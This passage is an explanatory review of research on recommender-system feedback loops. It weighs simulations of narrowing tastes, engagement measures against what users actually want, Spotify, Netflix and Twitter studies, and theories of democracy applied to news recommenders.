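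The simulations used communities of 100 users whose enjoyment of each item never changed. Users knew fairly well what they would enjoy, but they favoured items near the top of the list. A user would choose the item in tenth place over the item in first only if it was worth more than six times as much to them. New items appeared among the recommendations every round.

The researchers trained some simulated systems once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations, and retrained others in every round after the first ten. They paired each user with the user the system identified as most similar and measured how many items both had consumed. They then compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal system that predicted exactly what everyone would enjoy.

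When the systems were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference then faded. With repeated retraining, every system except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the difference kept growing without making users any better off. Users who got less enjoyment from their choices generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour.

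Chaney and colleagues conclude that the loop leads people to consume "a more narrow range of items", but they measured overlap between users. Two people who watch the same fifty varied films overlap completely. The simulation is good evidence that retraining alone can make people's choices converge, but it doesn't show that any one person's choices became narrower.

Noordeh and colleagues measured variety within each user's recommendations. They fitted a standard collaborative filtering model to 94,157 ratings by 1,000 MovieLens users, and in their main run gave each simulated user 100 new films per round for 40 rounds. The average distance between films, calculated from descriptive tags, fell from 6.75 before the simulation to 6.30 by the tenth round, a drop of about 7%.

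The simulated users accepted every recommendation and gave each film exactly the rating the system had predicted, so the software was retraining on its own predictions. No user could dislike a film or look for something else. By the tenth round, each had watched 1,000 films, which would take nearly three years at one a night. The result shows how this model behaves without the corrections real viewers provide when they skip a film, abandon it halfway or search for another.

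The finding that users cannot escape by changing their ratings is also based on a limited search. The researchers tried several optimisation methods, as well as adding high ratings for random films or for films far from the user's history. None of these substantially widened the recommendations. Escape was hard to find in this simulation, but an untested set of ratings might still work.

### When interest runs to an extreme

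In the drifting version of the example, taste follows whatever the viewer watches. Jiang and colleagues, in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse a rule under which interest can also reinforce itself. They define an echo chamber as the effect on the user when repeated exposure strengthens or weakens their interest in an item or category. They use "filter bubble" only for the recommender's selection of limited content to show.

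In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike. The chance that the user clicks on the item when it appears is

chance of a click = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−μ)

A click raises μ by a small step δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. Suppose δ is 0.01. If μ is 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so μ rises by 0.0046 on average each time the item appears. If μ is −1, the chance is 27%, and μ falls by the same average amount. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to grow stronger.

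The paper calls interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. With several items, it measures the distance as

distance = √ Σ [μ now − μ at the start]²

Under weak degeneracy, this distance eventually exceeds any limit but may shrink again. Under strong degeneracy, it eventually stays above any limit. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has a chance of rising when it is above some level and a chance of falling when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest has a maximum size and that, at both extremes, the average outward change stays above some minimum.

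Interest does not have to behave like this. In a simpler version without chance, each exposure multiplies the gap between a person's interest and a resting level by 1 + k. The gap doubles in about seven exposures if k is 0.1 and halves in about seven if k is −0.1. When it shrinks, interest settles towards the resting level however often the item appears. Someone whose enthusiasm for romances fades back to normal after a binge would fit this second case.

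Jiang and colleagues then compared five algorithms. Each chose five items out of 100 for one simulated user, 5,000 times. From the fastest to the slowest at driving interests to extremes, they were:

- Optimal oracle: knows how strongly the user's interest in each item responds, and shows the items with the largest steps.
- Oracle: knows the user's current interests exactly, and shows the five highest.
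- Thompson sampling: guesses each item's appeal at random, with wilder guesses for items it knows less about, and shows those with the highest guesses.
- Upper confidence bound: shows items it has never shown before, then favours those it has shown rarely.
- Random: picks any five items.

With every algorithm except the random one, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most. Random recommendations also changed interests, but much more slowly.

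Exact knowledge of the user sped up the drift in interests, but adding a little random error to the oracle sped it up further, because the system happened to recommend items whose appeal grew more quickly. Only larger errors slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items stopped it for the three algorithms without perfect knowledge, but not for either oracle. Of the three, Thompson sampling needed the most new items.

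The simulation drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click made the user less interested. According to the paper, interest in every item runs to an extreme, but its condition for strong degeneracy fails for these items. Their μ tends to fall when it is above zero and rise when it is below zero. The runaway results come from the other half of the items, so even within this model the outcome depends on an assumption about people that the researchers did not take from data.

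### A user who stays ahead of the predictions

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) objects that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated. Collaborative filtering works because a user's reaction to one film helps predict their reaction to similar films. Kalimeris and colleagues use matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. The higher the score, the more the system expects the user to like the item and the more likely it is to recommend it.

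The simulated user then reacts a little more strongly than the system predicts. For an item with a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67% chance that the user will like it, but the actual chance is 83% for a user halfway along the paper's scale of sensitivity. The system raises its scores in response, which makes the user's reactions stronger again. Negative scores become more negative in the same way.

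Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process can stay at rest only if the user is completely indifferent to everything. A user who starts anywhere else moves further from indifference in every round. In simulations, users became nearly certain to like or dislike items, and recommendations concentrated on items that matched users' initial tastes.

The proof depends on a model that defines the user's reactions in terms of the system's predictions. If the system mistook the 70/30 viewer for a horror fan, the viewer in the model would start to like horror. The modelled user can't get bored or correct a mistake.

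The researchers also ran a live test on Facebook's video recommender. A classifier estimated which videos contained borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. The test covered users for whom such videos made up over 25% of what they saw, averaged over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the researchers multiplied these videos' scores by 0.1, and a control group of the same size kept the ordinary ranking. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

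The increase is evidence that the ranking had been showing these people more borderline content than was good for engagement, which such systems try to predict. The treated group saw fewer of the videos because the researchers had lowered the videos' scores. Since the test did not separately measure how much people still wanted the videos, the increase is not evidence that the loop had changed their tastes.

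### The snapshot and the trend

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with purchase and listening records, which show people choosing the same item repeatedly. The Amazon data covered 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. They trained each system on four months of real records, used the next two months to tune and test it, then simulated two years, retraining every month. On each simulated day, users made as many choices as they had on that day in the real data.

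The main setting is the adoption rate, the probability that a choice comes from the system's list of 20 recommendations. The researchers tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. For the remaining choices, users picked from a set of items they were assumed to know about. Generally popular items made up 40% of that set, the user's own past favourites another 40%, and unfamiliar items the last 20%. They tested eight algorithms and ran each configuration five times. Six of the algorithms were forms of collaborative filtering, and the other two also used information about users and items.

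They measured individual diversity by using the Gini index to calculate how unevenly each person's choices were spread over the items that person had consumed.

At the end of the two years, individual users' consumption was generally more even at higher adoption rates. The effect was strong for every algorithm on Last.fm. On Amazon it was mild, and with some algorithms consumption was slightly less even at intermediate adoption rates. Demand across all Amazon users became more concentrated as adoption rose. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini index for this overall demand rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When SpectralCF's adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, already the bestseller, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, overall concentration changed little.

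When the adoption rate stayed fixed, individual consumption became steadily less even over time in both datasets and under every algorithm. With higher adoption, consumption started out more even, but the trend towards unevenness was similar. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the widening seen in snapshots is "illusory" and that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume.

That conclusion goes too far, because the trend also appeared at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody followed a recommendation. The rule for users' own choices can produce repetition by itself, since it keeps showing them past favourites. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing users at different adoption rates after the same number of months, and on Last.fm the recommender still comes out better in that comparison. Similarly, in Nguyen's long-run data on real MovieLens users, users'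 range narrowed whether or not they followed recommendations, but it narrowed less for those who did.

The Gini index also ignores how many different items a person consumes. A shopper who has bought four items once each scores 0. If the same shopper later has bought coffee nine times and five other items once each, the score is 0.48, even though the range has grown from four items to six. The score can also fall when the range barely grows. Barlacchi and colleagues found that SpectralCF's apparent gain in diversity on Last.fm came mostly from people spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already played, and very little came from discovering new ones.

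### Language models as users

More recent simulations replace formulas for user choice with language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* compares two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec, which produce item codes. It uses Amazon data on about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender shows every simulated user five items, a language model acting as that user picks one, and the recommender retrains. The language model bases its choices on a profile drawn from the user's real purchases, which it revises every five rounds.

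The variety of categories on users' lists fell in almost every case. The exception was OneRec on toys, where variety at the finest category level stayed about 50% above its first-round level. For office products, the generative systems gave different users lists that overlapped less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ended at 0.064 for OneRec and 0.108 for TIGER, compared with 0.138 for Mamba4Rec and 0.223 for SASRec.

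The researchers conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to this kind of narrowing. The results for toys are more mixed, since TIGER had the lowest final overlap at 0.014 but OneRec had the highest at 0.057. Exposure became more concentrated on popular items in all four systems. It was already highly concentrated in the first round for TIGER and OneRec, with Gini indexes above 0.9, while the two conventional systems rose from below 0.6 to 0.907 and 0.760.

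In the generative systems, most of the narrowing was in the first, broadest parts of the codes. On office products, variety fell by 54% in TIGER's first code and by 13% in its last. The ten most common first codes rose from 27% of recommendations to 87%. TIGER recommended most users items from a few broad regions of the catalogue, but still varied the items within them. The largest version of OneRec kept 129 first codes in use, compared with 63 for the smallest.

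These figures compare systems under one set of rules, and the researchers warn against treating them as estimates of how narrow real feeds become. They ran each configuration once and did not check the simulated users' choices against those of real users. Every simulated user also had to pick one of the five items listed, so an action fan shown five romances would still add a romance to the record.

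Letting simulated users refuse may not be enough to make them realistic. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a study of shopping conversations in which simulated shoppers still behaved differently from real people, even though they were told to quit if they became too annoyed. It also cites work in which the same behavioural instruction had very different effects on different language models. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that giving a simulated user a behavioural trait can change what it appears to like, and so distort measures of its satisfaction. For example, a researcher who makes some simulated users more adventurous may accidentally change their tastes.

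*Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026) suggests having a person and a language model play the same user and choose from the same fixed list. A single comparison can reveal a problem with the simulator but isn't enough to validate it. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) proposes test users designed to probe extreme cases, because a realistic model of users is at least as hard to build as a good recommender. A test user who clicks only on romances resembles few real people but can show how quickly a system stops recommending everything else.

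### Which assumptions to vary

Small choices by the researcher can reverse a simulation's result. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' simulation. They at first paired users by their true tastes, whereas the original had paired them by the system's own estimate of similarity, a difference of one line of code. Two of the algorithms made users less alike than the ideal system did, but all of them made users more alike when the original pairing was used.

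Both pairings are reasonable, but they measure different things. A system tends to give similar lists to users it scores as similar, so pairing users by those scores is likely to find more overlap. Using the original definition, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) reproduced the main pattern of the original finding in *T-RECS*, with 400 runs per algorithm where Chaney and colleagues had used ten. They also reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and other online systems and found very little consistency in what the studies measured.

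Some studies seem to contradict each other only because they use different measures. Aridor and colleagues found reduced narrowing within each user, but their results on overlap between users agree with those of Chaney and colleagues, as Winecoff and colleagues point out.

The rules for users matter just as much. The table below takes the drifting-taste example and changes one assumption at a time.

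| Assumption changed | Taste for action after 20 months |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| All ten films each month come from the home screen | 4% |
| Five of the ten films come from searching | 11% |
| Taste moves a hundredth of the way each month, not a tenth | 26% |
| Taste also moves a tenth of the way back towards 70/30 each month | 17% |
| The home screen shows list B | 30% |

The speed of drift is the assumption about the viewer that makes the largest difference and is the hardest to observe. The pull back towards the original taste also affects the long-term outcome. With it, the taste for action settles at about 17% instead of eventually approaching zero, as it would in the first four rows.

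Before believing a simulated bubble, a reader should check whether it still appears when users' tastes drift more slowly, when users get somewhat bored with repetition, and when they can refuse a recommendation or search for something else. The simulation should also include a group that gets no recommendations. The recommender should be tested with a catalogue that gains new titles, with less frequent retraining, and with the step that many commercial systems use to diversify their lists. Results should cover variety within and between users, over several runs with different random seeds.

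A simulation should also reproduce a known fact about real users that its designers did not build in. For MovieLens, an obvious test is whether simulated users who follow recommendations narrow less than those who ignore them. Noordeh and colleagues' simulation cannot be tested this way because all its users follow every recommendation.

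## How to check whether users are better off

A service could prove by experiment that its recommender narrows what people watch and still not know whether they are worse off. Most of its evidence is clicks and plays. People click before they have seen the video, so a click mainly records what they expected from the title and picture. Finishing a video is somewhat better evidence, but people also finish videos that started automatically because they are too tired to look for something else.

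Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are implied by people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Recommenders learn almost entirely from revealed preferences.

### Impulse and considered judgement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. Refilling a bowl of salad would be a safe choice, but the guest eating chips may want more or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which by watching the guest eat.

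Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a considered side, and treat the considered side's judgement as what the user really wants. The user watches videos one after another. Each video has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, a quality the researchers call "moreishness". If it does appeal, the user goes straight on to the next video; otherwise, the considered side decides whether to leave.

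After each video, there is a probability q that the considered side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. Until then a video is worth v on average, and W is the value of spending the same time on something else. The expected results are:

videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos the user wanted and the second covers those watched on impulse afterwards. A user who expects a negative net benefit doesn't open the app. The table shows some results when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

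| Feed | p | q | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from five videos to six. One leaves the user better off and the other worse off, but a platform that measures only session length records the same improvement for both. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p changes, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

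Moreish videos can also be better ones. If v in this example rises with p, from 1.5 towards 2.5, the net benefit grows until p is about 0.55, when sessions last about 6 videos. Sessions reach their maximum of about 12 videos when p is 0.87, but by then there is no net benefit. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net benefit over only part of the range.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and goes wrong only because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. However, the model contains no data from real users, and it assumes that they can judge well enough whether a visit is worthwhile. It also doesn't measure variety. One viewer might value ten romances while another just finds it hard to stop watching them, and a varied feed of short videos can be very hard to stop watching too. If viewers watch more with list A (ten romances) than with list B (seven romances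 and three action films), they might value list A more or just find it harder to stop.

### The case for trusting people's choices

The obvious objection is that people know their own tastes. Someone who says they want to watch *Rashomon* and then plays *Ace Ventura* may prefer *Ace Ventura*. Economists have traditionally given more weight to choices than to survey answers, because answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. A service that decides a viewer has watched enough romance also replaces the viewer's judgement with its own.

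Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. They placed songs in a mathematical space where songs that often share a playlist lie close together, and measured how similar each listener's songs were, on average, to the centre of that listener's taste. Listeners whose songs cluster tightly are specialists, and those with more spread-out songs are generalists.

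In a one-week test, researchers randomly varied how Spotify chose songs for 540,000 users of its free version who opened playlists devoted to particular decades. Choosing the songs closest to a listener's taste, rather than the most popular ones, raised the number of songs played by 25.7% among specialists, whose tastes are narrow, and by 10.0% among generalists. Skips rose less, by 2.9% and 4.7% respectively, so close matching worked for both groups, and better for specialists.

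Breadth of taste was also fairly stable. Listeners' scores correlated at 0.72 between consecutive months and at 0.56 a year apart. That fits the idea that some people are specialists by nature, but a recommender that kept offering the same kind of music could also have kept the scores stable.

The argument assumes that people have tried enough to know what they like. If a viewer has never seen a documentary, the absence of documentaries from their viewing history doesn't show that they dislike them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a consumer who learns from each experience and a provider who can help or hinder that learning. In the model, some patterns of consumption reveal what the person likes, while others sustain a mistaken belief or prevent learning.

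Whether the charge of paternalism is fair depends on what the service changes. Hiding romances from someone who wants them would override a choice. List B overrides very little, because its three action films come from a genre the viewer has chosen 30 times. Adding documentaries the viewer never asked for would need a better justification. In either case, the service can ask viewers what they want instead of deciding for them.

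### Listeners with broad tastes stay longer

Anderson and colleagues also found that specialists were more likely than generalists to leave Spotify. They took tens of millions of people who subscribed in July 2018, checked who was still active a year later, and compared those who had played similar numbers of songs. Among the least active subscribers, specialists left at a rate 30 percentage points above the service's average, and generalists 5 points above it. Among very active subscribers, specialists were 3 points above the average and generalists 7 points below it.

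Generalists on the free version were also more likely to start paying. Among the most active free users, extreme generalists became subscribers at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points for extreme specialists.

The link between wide listening and staying subscribed does not show that a service can keep its customers by giving them more variety, because it may have causes that more varied recommendations would not change. Anderson and colleagues point out that both may be signs of a keen music lover. A shared account could produce the same pattern, because a family plays more kinds of music than one person and has more people who would object to cancelling. Some specialists may also have moved most of their listening to a rival service and kept Spotify for one kind of music.

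The researchers compared music that people had found for themselves with music that the service had selected. For most listeners, the music they found themselves was more varied. Those whose listening broadened over the year also shifted from the service's selections towards their own playlists. But people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something different, so these patterns may not mean that algorithms narrow taste. The service's selections also included charts and editors' playlists, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

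Only a long experiment that randomly assigned users to more or less varied recommendations could settle whether narrow personalisation leaves them better off. Spotify's podcast experiment randomised personalisation, but it lasted only two weeks. Anderson and colleagues warn that such a test is hard to design because a "diverse" selection can be anything from well curated to completely random.

### Asking people about the list

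Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, asked people directly. They used ratings from BookCrossing, a community of readers who exchange books. After they removed rarely mentioned books and inactive members, the data covered 10,339 users, 6,708 books and 361,349 ratings.

For each reader, the software built a list of ten books from the 50 highest-ranked. The top-ranked book stayed first. To fill each later place, the software combined a book's original rank with a second rank for how little it resembled the books already chosen. The researchers varied the weight on the second rank from 0% to 90%.

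They did this for two kinds of collaborative filtering. The user-based kind finds people with similar histories, as in Dev's example, and the item-based kind finds books that the same people tend to rate alike. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that item-based systems were especially likely to produce repetitive lists. Amazon used an item-based system, and one of the researchers got only Heinlein's books from it, while another complained of getting only Tolkien's.

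In held-out tests, accuracy fell as lists became more varied, most steeply between weights of 20% and 40%. The researchers then invited BookCrossing members to an online survey, and 2,125 completed it. Each saw one of 12 kinds of list, so about 177 people judged each kind. They could rate their interest in each book and then answered questions about the list as a whole.

Interest in the individual books generally fell as variety increased. But with item-based filtering, people's rating of the whole list rose until variety had a weight of 40%, then fell. At 90%, they liked the list less than the original. With user-based filtering, variety made no measurable difference to how much people valued the list.

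At weights of up to 40%, no more than three of the ten books changed on average. Lists A and B also differ by three films, so the result is encouraging for list B, but it is weaker than later summaries of a "satisfaction gain" suggest. The rise and fall in the item-based ratings was significant only at p < 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. People also rated lists of books they mostly hadn't read, so the survey measured how appealing a list looked rather than how much they enjoyed the books.

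Ziegler and colleagues also found that people rated a list higher overall when its books interested them and they felt it covered more of their reading interests. Together, these two judgements accounted for about 30% of the variation in overall ratings. Each person made these judgements and gave the overall rating in the same sitting, so part of the link may be that someone in a good mood gives high marks to everything.

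### Asking people about each post

On social media, there is a similar gap between what people do and what they say they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

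Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. But when Milli and colleagues asked users about the political tweets this ranking selected, users did not prefer them to the political tweets in the chronological set.

The researchers also built a third timeline from the collected tweets that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but may also have contained more posts that agreed with the person's views. Following stated preferences can therefore make a feed less hostile but also narrower.

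Some kinds of behaviour come closer to people's considered views than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They asked users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. They correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values in their feed, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

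Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. Likes and reposts matched people's values better than replies did, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the code Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

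Epstein and colleagues did not test experimentally whether replies caused the mismatch, and their data on personal engagement came from just 149 people. People's values are also an imperfect guide to what they want to read, since someone who cares deeply about nature may still open X for the football. The result is still a good reason not to treat every interaction as approval.

### Accurate predictions and bored users

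Surveys measure what people want now, which may depend on what they have had a chance to get used to. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, by Samsun Knight, describes a model in which a recommender predicts people's choices accurately while its service becomes less satisfying. The full version is "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026).

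Knight's main assumption is that enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity and then falls. A new kind of music may sound unpleasant until the listener learns to hear it, and a favourite becomes stale if it is played all the time. Older economic models of taste included only the rise. Knight also assumes that tastes develop over years, whereas platforms judge their recommendations over weeks or months.

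Suppose a viewer rates romances 8 out of 10 when only a few are recommended at a time, but 5 when every recommendation is a romance. The same viewer would rate a first documentary 4 and a sixth one 8. A service that has been showing only romances tries one documentary, records a 4, and goes back to romances because 5 is higher. It correctly predicts 5 for the next romance, and it predicts 4 for another documentary. It never finds out that the viewer would rate the sixth documentary 8, or would rate romances higher if it showed fewer of them.

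Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the system's predictions are correct as long as it keeps behaving the same way. More data of the same kind would only reinforce those predictions.

*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes in more detail the two kinds of recommender that Knight studied. The first treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignores the effect of its own past recommendations. It eventually stops recommending anything new. It may also alternate between a good item it has overplayed and a poor one, without detecting that people need a break from the good one. The second accounts for how familiarity works but optimises only for the short term, so it stops recommending unfamiliar styles before people have learned to like them.

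Knight also ran 1,000 simulated trials. Moderate prediction errors increased users' long-run enjoyment because they led the system to pause overplayed items and recommend unfamiliar ones. Large errors reduced enjoyment. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could add variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes.

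The model contains no data from listeners or viewers, and its results depend on how quickly people tire of something and how quickly they recover. If the viewer's appetite for romance returns after a day, list A does little harm. But Knight's account implies that people should get bored faster with recommendations tuned for short-term engagement than with selections by human editors. He proposes testing this by comparing algorithmic playlists with curated ones over time.

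### What platforms count as long-term satisfaction

Recent industry research covers longer periods and looks at more than clicks, but it rarely measures satisfaction. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users. Better recommendations increased engagement, led people to rely on recommendations more, and moved plays from a few hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. This is good evidence that improving a recommender need not concentrate viewing on blockbusters. But the rise in engagement doesn't by itself show that users were better off, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement rises both when a feed gets better and when it only gets harder to stop using.

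Spotify reported in August 2026 that a new podcast recommender had increased discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% and listening outside people's habits by up to 5.4%, according to Salvador. Discovering a show does little for a listener who drops it after one episode. Spotify has also tested systems that use early signals to estimate whether someone will keep listening to a newly found podcast over two months. Continued listening is a better sign that users are better off, though it is still a measure of behaviour.

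Some research uses "long-term" to mean a single session. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, train a music recommender to maximise what they call long-term user satisfaction. Each track earns 1 point for a like, plus up to 0.1 for how much of it the person played. The system adds up the points across one unbroken run of recommended tracks, with each track counting 10% less than the one before. This takes in more than the next track, but a listener who enjoyed the session and cancelled the following week would still count as a success.

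The most promising evidence that satisfying users can also be good for business comes from a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, which Milli and colleagues describe. The experts agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about individual posts and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can make people more likely to keep using the service. Their agreement is weaker evidence than published experiments, and platforms still rank posts mainly by engagement.

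### Testing lists A and B

Suppose a service randomly gives list A to 10,000 viewers with the 70/30 history and list B to another 10,000, refreshing the titles regularly for 12 weeks. The figures below are invented, but the research above makes each difference plausible.

| Measure | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Films finished per viewer each month | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Average interest in each title (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
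| Rating of the whole list (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Evenings that viewers regretted the next day | 18% | 14% |
| Viewers still active after 12 weeks | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Viewers who pressed "show me less like this" | 4% | 5% |

List A scores higher on viewing and on interest in single titles. Interest in single titles has the same weakness as an accuracy score, because it measures films one at a time. Asking users about the whole list, as in Ziegler and colleagues' survey, avoids that problem. In this example, list B scores higher on that question.

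Surveys can also mislead if unhappy users leave before they answer. For example, if 60 of every 100 viewers are satisfied with each list, but list A drives away 20 of the dissatisfied ones, a survey would find 75% of list A's remaining 80 viewers satisfied, compared with 60% for list B. The service should therefore draw its sample from everyone it assigned to each list and try to reach those who have left.

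Regret comes closest to measuring considered judgement in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense. The service could ask viewers the next day whether they would spend the evening the same way again. Their answers may reflect regret about staying up late more than regret about the film. Viewers also can't regret missing an action film they didn't know was available, so a low regret score for list A wouldn't show that the missing films didn't matter.

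The difference in the share of viewers still active is too small to distinguish from chance. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.6 percentage points would take about 66,000 viewers in each group. People also keep subscriptions because of one series, or because they forget to cancel. Even when viewers choose to return, this shows only that the service is worth more to them than the alternative, not how much more. In the earlier table, the users with net benefits of 2.5 and 0.2 both come back.

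The use of controls is the hardest result to interpret. Viewers with list B may press the button because they dislike the action films, while viewers with list A have no button for a genre missing from their list. Few people use such controls, and many who do still struggle to get the recommendations they want. The 19 people interviewed for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) wanted more influence over personalisation, but that doesn't show they would use a control if they had one.

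Averages can also hide specialists' preferences. List B's lead of 0.2 in the whole-list rating could mean that every viewer likes it slightly more, or that 70% of viewers rate it half a point higher than list A and 30% rate it half a point lower. To find out, the service could give each viewer both lists in different weeks, in random order, and ask beforehand whether they still want action films. If those who say no consistently prefer list A, the service has good reason to let them keep it.

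## What changes when the content is news or politics

Recommending ten romances to a viewer who wants them doesn't make anyone else worse off. Narrow news recommendations can, because people use news to decide how to vote, and their votes affect others. Suppose a local news site gives each of a town's 10,000 readers a list they enjoy. Football fans get football and parents get school news. Nobody gets the report that the water company falsified its safety tests, because few people click on stories about water. Every reader could give their list the top rating and renew their subscription, yet nobody would know enough to hold the company to account.

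Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, describes two roles of the media in a democracy: informing citizens, which includes warning them about misconduct, and providing a forum where people meet and weigh each other's ideas. Personalisation can help to inform people, since readers differ in what they know and need. But as each list is fitted more closely to its reader, readers may have less in common to discuss.

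### Topics and viewpoints

Most of the diversity measures described so far count topics or genres. A news page might carry twelve stories, two each on the economy, health, crime, schools, transport and climate. Its topic entropy would be 2.58, the highest possible for six categories, even if all twelve stories took the government's side. Variety of topic and variety of viewpoint can also change separately, as they seemed to on the news sites that Michiels and colleagues studied.

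Viewpoints are harder to label than topics. A newspaper's sections usually show what a story is about, but someone has to judge whose side it takes. Researchers often use substitutes for that judgement, such as which parties an article mentions or whether it frames crime as a matter of policing or of poverty. These can mislead. For example, an article attacking a party may mention it as often as one praising it.

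Researchers can also confuse slant with diversity, which Stray and colleagues advise them to keep apart. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), a feed of ten centrist articles and a feed with five articles from each extreme both have an average slant of 0, so an auditor can't distinguish them by the average alone.

### Four ideas of democracy

How much variety the public needs depends on what citizens are supposed to do. Helberger compares three theories of democracy, touches on a fourth, and derives a different kind of recommender from each.

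In the liberal theory, citizens choose their representatives and otherwise live as they please. They need enough information to vote and a warning when something goes badly wrong, but nobody should make them follow politics every day. A recommender that serves cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if that is what people freely choose. Helberger suggests that some filter bubbles could be "expertise bubbles", which help specialists learn more about their field. The dangers on this view are manipulation, loss of privacy, and a few companies gaining too much power over opinion. Readers should therefore be able to adjust the recommender. However, some readers in Liu, Shivaram and colleagues' study apparently stayed in their bubble even with more control.

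Citizens have a much larger role in the participatory theory and should take an active part in public life. Under this theory, a recommender should represent the main viewpoints in proportion to their place in society, including some that readers didn't ask for. It might nudge someone who reads only sport to try a political story. Emotional or even activist writing is welcome if it gets people involved.

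Under the deliberative theory, people form their opinions by encountering opposing arguments, so viewpoints should get equal space however many people hold them. Personalisation can help, because a system that knows what a reader believes can find the article most likely to challenge that belief. The recommended articles should be calm and balanced in tone, so a list that rouses people to action could do well by the participatory standard but badly by this one.

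Critical theories start from the fact that some groups are rarely heard. A critical recommender would give marginalised voices more than a proportional share and include provocative material. Helberger doubts that the market would produce one, but thinks public broadcasters or campaign groups might. On the critical view, a bubble can even be useful if it gives members of a marginalised group a place to gain the confidence to speak out.

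Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender. The same narrow list can be a fault under one theory of democracy and legitimate under another. A newspaper can also put the stories everyone should see on its front page and use recommendations for further reading, so anyone judging its recommender should look at the rest of the site too.

### Comparing a news list with a norm

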